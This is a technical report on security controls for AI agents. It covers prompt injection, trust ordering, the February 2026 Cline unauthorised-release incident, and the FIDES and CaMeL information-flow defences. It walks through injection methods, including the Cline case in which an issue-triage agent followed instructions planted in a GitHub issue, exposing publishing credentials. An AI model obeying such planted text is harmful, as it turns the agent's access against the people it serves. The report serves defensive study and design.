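# Security controls for agentic AI workflows: tool access, scoped identities, provenance and injection testing

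## How text that an agent reads can change what it does

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through software tools to complete a task. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model instructions and context, runs the actions specified in that text and returns the results. Tools are the functions the model can use, such as reading a file, sending an email or running a command. An agentic workflow applies the model, harness and tools to a job such as repairing a program, sorting support tickets or paying invoices.

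Much of what an agent must read to do its work comes from people with no authority over it, such as customers, suppliers or strangers posting on public web pages. Some of that text contains instructions, or phrases that look like instructions, and a model may follow them. An organisation can limit what the agent reads, which tools it loads, what it can access and what it may do unasked. Where to set these limits depends on how the agent's loop works.

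### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents differ in detail but follow much the same order.

1. A person makes a request, for example to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.
2. The harness builds a prompt. This is a list of items: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the computer the agent is working on and, last, the request.
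3. The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text, and generates further tokens.
4. Those tokens form either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints the README file.
5. If the model has asked for a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the output to the prompt.
6. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user and asks for no more tools.

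To open a file or send an email, the model outputs text that names a tool and its arguments. The harness, not the model, then runs the tool, so other software can block the request before the action happens.

The prompt also grows as the agent works. In Codex, each prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. A sentence from a file the agent opened at the third call is still in the prompt at the fortieth, unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save space.

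Developers try to rank what goes into the prompt. Codex gives each item of the initial prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) to indicate how much weight it should carry. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) gives the usual order of trust, from most to least trusted, as developer, operator, user and environment. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent, and the environment includes whatever the tools bring back. Chu finds that most implementations treat material from the environment as highly trusted, although it should be trusted least.

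### Instructions and data in one stream

SQL injection is an older version of this problem. An attacker types a database command into a web form that expects a name or an address, and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately so that it never runs the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this fix does not carry over to language models. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whether they come from the operator's policy or a stranger's web page, and nothing in that mechanism ensures that only the operator's tokens can act as instructions. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection was.

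*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates role labels and delimiters as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. Two experiments from 2026 give some idea of how far short of one they fall.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers to identify roles from models' internal activations. They used identical passages of ordinary web text wrapped in different role tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then tested the classifiers on text that sounded like a user but carried the tag for tool output. In one model, the classifier put the probability of user text at 87.6% and of tool output at 9.3%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it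 was highest. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the tags do not reliably separate the roles.

The other experiment measured only behaviour. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, built a benchmark of 1,080 scenarios in which up to five sources give instructions that no single reply can satisfy. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the scenarios from a guide, and the researchers reviewed every batch. In one scenario, the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specify a different way to capitalise field names, and a small Qwen model followed the tool result. The researchers kept the wording of the instructions fixed, varied their position, role and label, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models.

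Which of two conflicting lines the models followed depended heavily on position. When both lines were in one message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line followed the first. When they were in separate messages, 23% to 63% did. When a later line conflicted with an operator's instruction at the start of the conversation, every Qwen model usually followed the later line, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the operator if they acted on one of the two. The models almost never mentioned the disagreement, flagging or hedging it in at most 2.92% of replies to two-way conflicts. These were open models of up to 122 billion parameters, and the conflicts were mostly over harmless matters, so the figures are a poor guide to how well the strongest commercial models resist an attack. They do show that models can follow later text over a system prompt even when the developer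 meant the system prompt to take priority.

An agent can mistake text for an instruction even when no attacker is involved. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) describes benign text that looks like an instruction, such as a programmer's to-do note or a formatting hint left in a summary, as a frequent source of real failures.

### Direct and indirect injection

Deliberately exploiting the weakness is called prompt injection, and it takes two forms. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override those of the developer or operator. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves instructions in content that the agent will read while working for someone else, and never uses the system. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in their CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it.

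Microsoft (2025) notes that such text can appear in emails, shared documents, web pages and the data that tools return, and that a plain text file is enough. The indirect form is harder for a company to deal with because the user is honest and properly logged in, the agent works with that user's permissions, and the user may never see the text that diverted it. Many diversions do no damage, and the harm depends on what the agent can do. Microsoft counts a diversion as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as a data leak or an action that the user did not intend.

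### The confused deputy and least privilege

Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate authority that is influenced into using it for someone who has none. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with agencies from four other countries, gives the example of a hypothetical procurement agent. To avoid friction, the company gives the agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. Through the agent, the attacker can alter contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. The logs look normal because the trusted agent carried out every recorded action.

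Engineers can usually fix a conventional confused deputy by making the program check on whose behalf it is acting. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because that check would rely on a distinction the model does not reliably make. Agent designers should therefore assume the worst case, that an attacker can use the agent's tools directly.

That assumption makes least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs, more important. A calendar assistant that can read everybody's meetings, when it needs only those of the person asking, already breaks the rule. David C also relays a stricter version, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to the level of whichever party's text it is processing. An agent reading mail from a stranger would then have only a stranger's access. The stricter rule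 is sound, but an assistant that lost access to the calendar whenever it opened an outside email would be much less useful. Much of the design work on agents aims to keep the protection without losing that much usefulness.

### An attempted action and its effect

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes a case in which a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository. The bug is in a parser, the part of a program that breaks input into pieces it can process. The agent can read the code and run tests that the company has approved, and it can propose a fix through a draft pull request, which is a change for others to review. It may not bypass security controls or put code into production.

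Suppose a file in the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved dependency (an outside software package) and switch off a security test. The harness reads the file because the task requires it, which adds the instructions to the model's prompt. The model may ignore them or request both changes.

If the model requests an unsafe change, other software determines whether it happens. In OpenAI's account, dependency and repository policies should block such changes. The agent is allowed to propose a fix but not to merge it into the main code. Controls on outgoing network traffic help contain the attempt, and activity records help people investigate it.

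The agent in this example has been fooled and may still waste time or propose a harmful change, but production is unchanged. OpenAI distinguishes here between an attempted action and a completed impact, which changes what counts as a security failure. A model's request for the wrong package is a bad decision, and it becomes an incident when the company ships the package. The distinction works less well when the harmful step is itself a read, because requiring approval for outgoing messages does not undo the agent's access to a confidential record.

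### Lowering the chance and limiting the effect

Some controls in the parser case would act on the model and others on its environment. Microsoft describes this as the difference between probabilistic and deterministic defences. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances, while a deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even though the model is unpredictable. OpenAI's guide makes a similar distinction between advisory checks and enforced controls.

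Microsoft's Spotlighting technique marks untrusted text with delimiters, a special character between words, or an encoding, and uses the system prompt to instruct the model not to obey the marked text. This defense is probabilistic because it depends on the model complying. Scanning incoming text for injections with classifiers and training the model to resist them are also probabilistic defenses.

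Training against injection has improved a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection in the company's automated tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means about one attempt in 480 still succeeded. If attempts were independent, which real ones are not, an attacker with 200 tries would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

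Repeated injection attempts can succeed much more often than a single attempt. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 model, on a task that involved operating a graphical interface. Without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Newer models do far better. The Decoder reports a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 on an outside test, and no successes in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes that model as the company's most robust yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection. These gains may be enough for low-stakes work, but for payments or production code, even a small failure rate matters against a patient attacker.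 Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* advises designers to expect that some attacks will succeed.

An enforced control works regardless of what the model decides. If the agent's credential cannot merge code, no text in the repository can make the agent merge it. But an enforced control only blocks effects that somebody foresaw. A rule against unapproved packages, for example, does not stop the agent from writing a flaw into the parser itself. Limits that are too tight also block legitimate work. Enforced controls and controls that depend on the model's decision are therefore both useful, but only an enforced control should be the sole protection against an effect that must never happen automatically.

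### Nine controls

The controls below act at different points in the loop. Continuous integration (CI), in the seventh row, means automatically building and testing software each time it changes.

| Control | What it is | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Content classification | Labels on data that show how far to trust its source and who may see it | As a document or tool result enters the prompt |
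| Task-scoped identities | Credentials that name the agent, the person it acts for and the task, and that expire with the task | At the start of the task, and at each system the agent tries to use |
| Tool loading | Rules on which tools the harness offers the model, including those from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for tools | Before the model can call a tool, and again when the tool changes |
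| Project boundaries | Limits that keep an agent on one project away from the files, credentials and data of others | Where the harness runs tool calls |
| Lineage tracking | A chain of records that links an output or action to the inputs that shaped it | From each tool result to the calls that follow it |
| Approvals | A decision by a person or an independent policy before an action that is costly, hard to reverse or visible outside the organisation | Between the model's request and the action |
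| Provenance tests in CI | Automatic checks on where code and its components came from | After a proposed change, before merging or release |
| Session tracing | A linked record of the inputs, tool calls, decisions and effects of one run | Throughout the run |
| Seeded injection exercises | Tests in which an organisation plants harmless instructions in its own content to see whether its controls hold | Across the whole loop, in planned trials |

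The controls in some rows can be either probabilistic or enforced. A label is only advice to the model unless the harness checks it before a tool call and refuses the call when untrusted text has shaped the arguments. Requiring approval can stop an action for certain, but the approver may be tired or may misread the request. Session tracing prevents nothing by itself, but it lets an investigator tell whether the parser agent only asked for the unapproved package or installed it.

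## The unauthorised Cline release of February 2026

Something close to the hypothetical parser case happened in February 2026 to Cline, an open-source AI coding assistant. Someone used Cline's publishing credential to release a version that its developers had not made. The attacker probably got in through an AI agent that read messages from strangers. The release did little harm, and Cline and several outside researchers published enough detail to show which controls would have stopped it.

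Cline is available as an extension for the VS Code editor, a plugin for JetBrains editors and a command-line program that developers install from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Its source code is on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue (a public bug report or request).

### An agent for incoming issues

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an automated workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read and responded to each new issue. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run shell commands. It could therefore run practically any program on the temporary machine that hosted the job. By default, Anthropic's software lets only people with write access to a repository start the agent. Anthropic's documentation page *Security* (2025) calls lifting that limit "a significant security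 risk" and says that doing so is suitable only for workflows with extremely limited permissions.

Cline had limited the workflow's permissions so that it could read the repository and write to issues but not change code. However, all the workflows on a repository's main branch shared one cache, whatever their other permissions. GitHub keeps files in this cache so that workflows need not fetch the same components every time. One of the workflows built and published a test version of Cline every night, and it held publishing credentials. Anyone who gained control of the issue agent could reach those credentials by tampering with cached files that the nightly workflow would later use.

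The security researcher Adnan Khan describes the disclosure in *Clinejection* (2026). Khan reported the weakness on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email, wrote again on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January and emailed again on 7 February. None of this led to a fix. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

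### The release and its effects

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody published version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm. Cline's security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), describes one addition, a script that ran during installation and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own computer. The main program file was identical to version 2.2.3's. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared.

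Developers and automated systems downloaded the bad version about 4,000 times, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), from the security company StepSecurity. That is roughly normal traffic. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports 418,545 downloads over the 30 days to 17 February, or about 4,650 every eight hours. The number of people affected is probably lower than the download count, since one person or build system can download a package repeatedly. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

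Researchers disagreed about how serious the release was. The advisory rates its severity as low. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without consent because it has broad access to files and commands and keeps a service running in the background. Plate found that the release neither installed nor started that service, and thought it closer to a prank than a serious attack. Plate's finding is the better guide to the effects of version 2.3.0 itself because it is more specific.

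The access that made the release possible was much more serious than what the release contained, which is why Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, objects to the low rating. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that the same installation script could have delivered software that steals passwords. The nightly workflows also held credentials for the VS Code extension, which Cline said had passed five million installs and many users update automatically. Cline had successfully replaced those credentials on 9 February.

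### Why the npm token still worked

Cline also tried to replace its npm credential on 9 February. The credential was a publishing token, which lets whoever holds it release new versions. Cline's staff deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

Cline had a second chance to catch the mistake. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold Cline credentials that still worked for npm and for OpenVSX, a registry of editor extensions. Khan forwarded the message to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token and that an audit of past releases had found nothing unauthorised. The audit was correct, but checking past releases could not show whether a stolen token still worked. After the release on 17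 February, Cline conceded to Khan that it should have investigated the warning more carefully.

Cline had already turned on trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a short-lived credential from a named build workflow instead of a stored token. Plate infers from the package's public metadata that Cline still allowed publishing with stored tokens, although npm's documentation strongly recommends restricting it. Turning this off would have made the stolen token useless, even though Cline had failed to delete it.

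The other setting was the token's lifetime. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced a default life of seven days and a maximum of 90 for new publishing tokens from mid-October 2025, while existing tokens kept their expiry dates. The 90-day maximum was too long to help. A seven-day token that existed on 9 February would have expired by the 16th, a day before the release. But somebody would have had to replace the nightly workflow's token every week, and GitHub acknowledges that frequent replacement is hard for automated workflows.

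### Cline's remediation

Cline revoked the correct token on 17 February and now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing. Each new version carries a signed record of the source code and workflow run that produced it. Staff who replace a credential must now test the old one or match its fingerprint, rather than rely on a management page alone.

Cline also removed the AI issue workflows and stopped using the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. It says future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access. When it published the post-mortem, the company was still setting up a formal process with deadlines for handling vulnerability reports, arranging outside audits of its build systems and reviewing its other automation credentials.

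### What Cline established and what others inferred

Cline has good evidence about what reached users. It audited every release from 21 December to 17 February on npm, the two registries for its VS Code extension and the JetBrains marketplace. For npm, staff unpacked each package from the original exposure period and compared it file by file with the source code of the same date. They matched the editor releases to tagged source code and to recorded workflow runs. They found only one unauthorised release, version 2.3.0, and no unauthorised changes to the source code.

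How the token was stolen is less certain. Cline explains how an attacker could have taken it through the issue agent and says that a third party used it, but does not document the theft. SafeDep says nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" used the issue-agent route.

Two researchers found signs of an attack on Cline before Khan's disclosure. Khan noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February. They resembled traces of a security testing tool that Khan had published, but Khan could not tell whether the intruder had got in through the issue agent. Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue containing injected instructions. An unknown account had opened it in Cline's real repository on 28 January, 12 days before the disclosure.

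According to Bargury, the account's owner found the idea in a copy of Cline's repository that Khan had used for testing. Khan confirmed that the copy had been public, but denied owning the account or testing openly on the real repository. A day earlier, the same account had targeted a New Relic test repository that Bargury says was set up for bug hunters. Bargury therefore thinks the actor was a bug hunter giving a demonstration, and attributes both the theft and the later release to that actor with high confidence.

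The recovered issue is strong evidence of an attempt. The evidence linking that account to the person who published version 2.3.0 three weeks later is weaker, because Bargury could not recover the files the account had used. If the dates are right, Khan's public disclosure did not prompt the theft. Cline had already had Khan's private report for nearly four weeks.

### Controls that would have broken the chain

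The researchers and Cline proposed several of the fixes below. This report's own assessment of how far each fix would have worked in this case assumes that the thief took the route Khan described.

**Strangers could start the agent.** Anthropic's default setting would have prevented this, but it would also have defeated the agent's purpose, because sorting public issues requires reading what strangers write. Cline could have had a maintainer look at each issue before starting the agent, but maintainers would then have had to do much of the work the agent was meant to save them.

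Claude Opus 4.5, the model in the workflow, followed the injected instructions in all of Khan's tests on the copy. A more resistant model would have made an attack less likely to succeed but would not have ruled it out. A stranger could also keep trying, and the account that Bargury traced opened and closed several more issues by 31 January.

The agent had shell access, but Khan recommended limiting it to reading files and making the few GitHub calls needed to sort issues. This would have stopped the attack whatever the model decided. An injected title might still have produced a wrong label or a foolish reply, but the agent could not have run an attacker's program. Cline now agrees, and equates giving a shell to a model that reads untrusted input with giving one to every GitHub user.

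**The agent's workflow shared a cache with the nightly one.** Khan also recommends keeping the cache out of workflows with publishing credentials, which would have stopped the attack at this point even with a stranger controlling the agent. In June, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that workflows can now read the main branch's cache but not write to it if people without write access can start them. Opening an issue needs no write access, so the rule should cover a workflow like Cline's. The change matters for projects whose maintainers do not know that their workflows share a cache. Cline's maintainers limited permissions carefully, which suggests that they may not have known.

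**A credential for test versions could publish real ones.** Cline released nightly test versions and ordinary versions under the same npm package name, and npm ties a token to a package. Khan suggested a separate package for nightly versions, with its own credential. The thief could still have published a bad nightly version, but not one that ordinary users would install.

**The token worked outside Cline's systems.** A short-lived credential stolen in late January would have expired by 17 February, but an intruder who acted at once from inside the nightly workflow could still have used it. PyPI, the Python package registry, has a similar system and warns that a weakness in a trusted workflow can be equivalent to a stolen credential.

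**Nobody had to approve the release.** Cline told Khan on 10 February that its production releases already required a maintainer's approval, but that check was part of Cline's release process, and the holder of the token could bypass it by publishing directly to npm. An approval step at the registry is harder to bypass. npm now offers one that holds a new version until a person approves it, and GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends that maintainers allow their workflows to publish only in this way. This step would have stopped the release if npm had accepted no older tokens and the approver had noticed that nobody at Cline had made the version.

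Ordinary security work could have been as effective as any of these measures. If Cline had acted on Khan's first report within three weeks, it would have removed the issue agent before the attempt on 28 January. Even after the theft, trying the old token once on 9 or 10 February would have exposed the mistake a week before the release.

### Controls that would only have helped afterwards

StepSecurity's monitoring flagged version 2.3.0 after 14 minutes. Cline's build workflow had published earlier releases with signed build records, but this one came from an ordinary user account and had none. The version remained available for almost eight hours, so early detection by an outside company did little to protect people who installed it in the meantime.

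Users could have protected themselves by waiting before installing new versions. Likhith describes a StepSecurity product that by default blocks package versions less than two days old when a developer proposes adding them to a project. A two-day wait would have kept out the unauthorised version, which Cline withdrew within eight hours, but it also delays urgent security fixes unless somebody makes an exception. Users could also have refused any version without a signed build record. Plate thinks people can check for one by hand only in the packages they choose themselves. Those packages bring in hundreds or thousands of others, which npm and similar tools would have to check.

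Good records would not have prevented the release either, but how much anyone could learn about it depended on them. Cline could rule out other unauthorised releases because it could compare each one with a workflow run and a source version. Bargury had to rely on a public archive to find out what the agent had done, because somebody had deleted the issue.

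## FIDES and CaMeL: labelling content and tracking where it goes

Cline's issue agent could run a stranger's program because the software around it handled a command the same way whether it originated with a maintainer or in the title of a public issue. Two research systems from 2025, Microsoft's FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL, track where content comes from using information-flow control, an older technique for limiting where data may travel inside a computer system. FIDES labels everything an agent reads and checks the labels before each tool call. CaMeL makes the model write its whole plan before any outside text arrives, then tracks every value that passes through the plan.

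### Labels in FIDES

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) label each piece of data for integrity and confidentiality. Integrity is either trusted or untrusted, depending on the source. Confidentiality is the set of people who may read the data. A record from a company database might be trusted and readable only by the finance team, while a web page is untrusted and readable by anyone.

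When the agent derives something from two items, the result takes the lower trust and keeps only the readers that both items allow:

(trust₁, readers₁) combined with (trust₂, readers₂) = (the lower of trust₁ and trust₂, readers₁ ∩ readers₂)

If one document is trusted and readable by A, B and C, and another is untrusted and readable by B, C and D, FIDES labels a summary of both as untrusted and readable only by B and C. Nobody can say exactly which parts of a prompt shaped a model's output, so FIDES makes the pessimistic assumption that all of them did.

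Tools assign the initial labels. A tool that fetches email can derive the permitted readers from the sender and recipients. It can also label fields separately, marking the mail server's timestamp as trusted and the message body as untrusted. The harness carries these labels from step to step. The model never assigns labels, so an attacker cannot change one by manipulating the model.

Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels against two basic rules. Under the integrity rule, a consequential action such as a payment may go ahead only if no untrusted content influenced the decision to take it. Under the confidentiality rule, data may go only to people in its reader set. For tools that send messages, Costa and colleagues usually require only one of the two rules to be satisfied. If the user asks to send a confidential file to someone outside its reader set, and nothing untrusted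 has entered the conversation, the engine allows the call on the assumption that the user meant it.

### An outside email and an outgoing message

Microsoft's June 2026 post *Information-flow control* gives the example of an assistant that answers email for a user called Alex. In the version below, one of the senders works outside the company.

1. Alex asks the assistant to deal with unanswered email. The request is trusted.
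2. The assistant reads an email from Priya, a colleague, with a preview of the quarterly sales. Its label is trusted, {Alex, Priya}.
3. The assistant reads an email from Marco, the outsider, who is curious about the sales. Its label is untrusted, {Alex, Marco}.
4. The conversation now contains both emails, so its label is untrusted, {Alex}.
5. The model drafts a reply to Marco that mentions the sales figures, and requests the tool that sends it.

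The conversation is untrusted, so the integrity rule fails. Marco is not in {Alex}, so the confidentiality rule fails too. The policy engine blocks the message or prompts Alex for approval.

If Priya had copied Marco on her email, its readers would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}. The combined set would then be {Alex, Marco}, and the reply could go out without Alex's approval even though the conversation is untrusted.

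The check works the same way whether Marco planted an instruction, made an ordinary request or benefited from a model's mistake. But it uses only labels, so in the second case Marco could still influence what the reply says, as long as Marco is allowed to read everything in it.

### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

With labels alone, one outside email makes the entire conversation untrusted, and the agent cannot take any consequential action for the rest of the run. Costa and colleagues measured the effect by testing a plain agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted injections. With GPT-4o and no attacks under way, the agent completed 93.3% of the Slack tasks without policy checks and 20% with them.

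FIDES recovers much of this by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, the model that chooses the next step. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the conversation has, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name as an argument to another tool, and the harness fills in the content when it makes the call. Because the planner never reads the text, the planner's label stays trusted.

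Suppose a user wants the top three emails in the inbox forwarded to a colleague on Slack. The planner requests the emails and receives a variable name, such as `#read_emails_0`, instead of their text. It then calls the messaging tool with the colleague as recipient and that variable as the message. The message contains untrusted text, but that text did not influence the decision to send it or the choice of recipient. A policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message body.

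A model has to read the text to summarise it, so FIDES passes the variable to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. FIDES puts that model's answer in a new variable, which is also untrusted. Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern.

Sometimes the planner needs the content of the text to choose its next step. It can open the variable, but doing so lowers its own label. It gives up less by querying the quarantined model with a question that has a restricted form of answer. For example, the planner needs only a yes or no to determine whether any of three emails requests a meeting. That answer gives an attacker one bit of influence and cannot contain an instruction. FIDES can include the type of answer in the label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted prose.

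### What label tracking can enforce

Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, meaning the agent never directly copies confidential data to a place where an unauthorised person can see it. The tracking can also enforce rules about the order of actions if the harness keeps a history of calls.

This kind of label tracking does not stop indirect leaks. If an agent reads a private file and then makes one of two harmless public calls depending on the contents, an observer can learn something from which call it made. A stronger property, non-interference, would rule this out, but in practice it would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read anything secret. The security model also doesn't cover leaks through the timing and size of network messages. Web browsers likewise allow some indirect leaks in order to stay usable.

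The proof also assumes an honest user, honest tool descriptions, tools that do what their makers intended, and correct labels. It covers only security. If the model misunderstands a request from Alex, the agent may pay the wrong bill even though every label is correct.

### CaMeL's plan and its record of values

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) fixes the sequence of actions earlier than FIDES does. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

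1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. It has seen no emails, web pages or other outside data.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the plan needs somebody to make sense of a text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model without tools, which returns a value such as a name or an address.
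4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value computed from others depends on all of theirs.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the tool, the arguments and their tags. It allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a program reads the messages in a Slack channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from them, and sends Bob a note saying "Meeting at 3pm". Someone who posts in the channel cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote it without seeing the channel. But they could post a false address for Bob, and the program would send the note there.

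CaMeL catches this because its interpreter has recorded that the address came from channel messages through the quarantined model. A policy that requires a trusted source for recipients then blocks the call. Investigators can also reconstruct a value's lineage from logs afterwards, but CaMeL must track it during the run to stop the call in time.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models a CaMeL-style agent in a small formal language with a non-interference theorem. In its example, too, a recipient address taken from an untrusted email stays marked untrusted wherever the program uses it.

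In practice, CaMeL differs from FIDES mainly in when planning happens. FIDES chooses one action at a time, and its planner may open a variable if it takes on the lower label. CaMeL's planner writes the whole plan at the start. Outside data can determine which of the plan's branches the interpreter follows, but it cannot add a new one.

Checking one call at a time can miss violations of rules that concern the whole run. For example, a security team might require the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes, and no single call breaks that rule. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the plan into a model of its possible states and checks that model against such rules before any tool runs. If a rule fails, the checker produces an example run that breaks it, which the planner uses to repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it can reject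 some safe plans.

CaMeL's protection also doesn't extend beyond a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent queried a database, another sent notifications and a third directed them. Each agent ran CaMeL, but with no data policies enabled. The directing agent included a summary of the database results in its instructions to the notification agent, which treated all of those instructions as trusted. An injection stored in the database therefore reached the notification agent's planner, and the agent sent applicants' details to an outside address.

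The proposed protocol sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the tags attached. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the new protocol. The protocol's average gain is small, but the database case shows that an attacker who knows how the agents are connected can succeed when the protocol isn't used. Agents complete fewer tasks with the protocol, though the loss is smaller with stronger models.

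### Tasks solved, attacks stopped and tokens spent

Costa and colleagues paired AgentDojo's user tasks with its injection tasks and ran them with GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark had scored wrongly, 152 injections succeeded against the undefended agent. By hiding text from the planner, FIDES without policy checks reduced this to 21, about as many as the 20 that succeeded against the best probabilistic defence in the comparison. With policy checks on, none succeeded.

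This is a good result, but the labelling made it easier to achieve. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company labelling its own data does not know in advance where attacks will appear.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, when nobody was attacking.

| Environment | No defence | Labels and policy checks only | FIDES with policy checks |
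|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the four environments, the agent completes about 84% of tasks with no defence, 44% with labels alone and 61% with FIDES. Hiding text recovers about 17 of the 40 percentage points lost with labels alone, but an agent that fails on 23 more tasks in every hundred is a much worse assistant. Costa and colleagues also report a loss of only 6.3%, but they measured it with FIDES's policy checks switched off, when some attacks get through.

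Some of the failures were intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the integrity rule forbids. Others were the model's mistakes, such as confusing variable names or reading a list it did not need. FIDES did worse than labels alone on the travel tasks because the policies already let the agent call many travel tools after reading untrusted content, so hiding content in variables only made the tasks harder.

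CaMeL did less well in an outside test with 2026 models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, ran it on AgentDojo as a comparison for their own defence. CaMeL lowered both the benchmark's utility score, which reflects completed tasks, and the success rate of the most successful type of attack. With GPT-5.6 Luna, utility fell from 73.8% to 57.0% and attack success from 100% to 36.1%. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, utility fell from 75.7% to 60.0% and attack success from 99.8% to 28.1%. With Qwen-3.8-27B, utility fell from 62.6% to 35.1% and attack success from 48.0% to 0.3%.

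Attacks could have reached success rates of 28% and 36% without adding steps to the plan, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. A false value can pass through a legitimate call if no policy forbids it, and AgentDojo counts some injections that only change the wording of an answer. Still, these rates are far higher than the 0.2% that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured on their own benchmark, so anyone adopting CaMeL should test it with the tools and policies they plan to use.

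Results for FIDES show a similar discrepancy on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. Li and colleagues found that attacks succeeded against FIDES 24% to 40% of the time, more often than against an undefended agent. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, tested Prudentia, a newer agent built on FIDES, on the same benchmark, and no attack succeeded with any of four models. They marked posts and issue descriptions as untrusted, and the website's own buttons and text boxes as trusted. How each team labelled the web pages probably explains much of the difference in results. If so, the labelling is as important as the system that enforces it.

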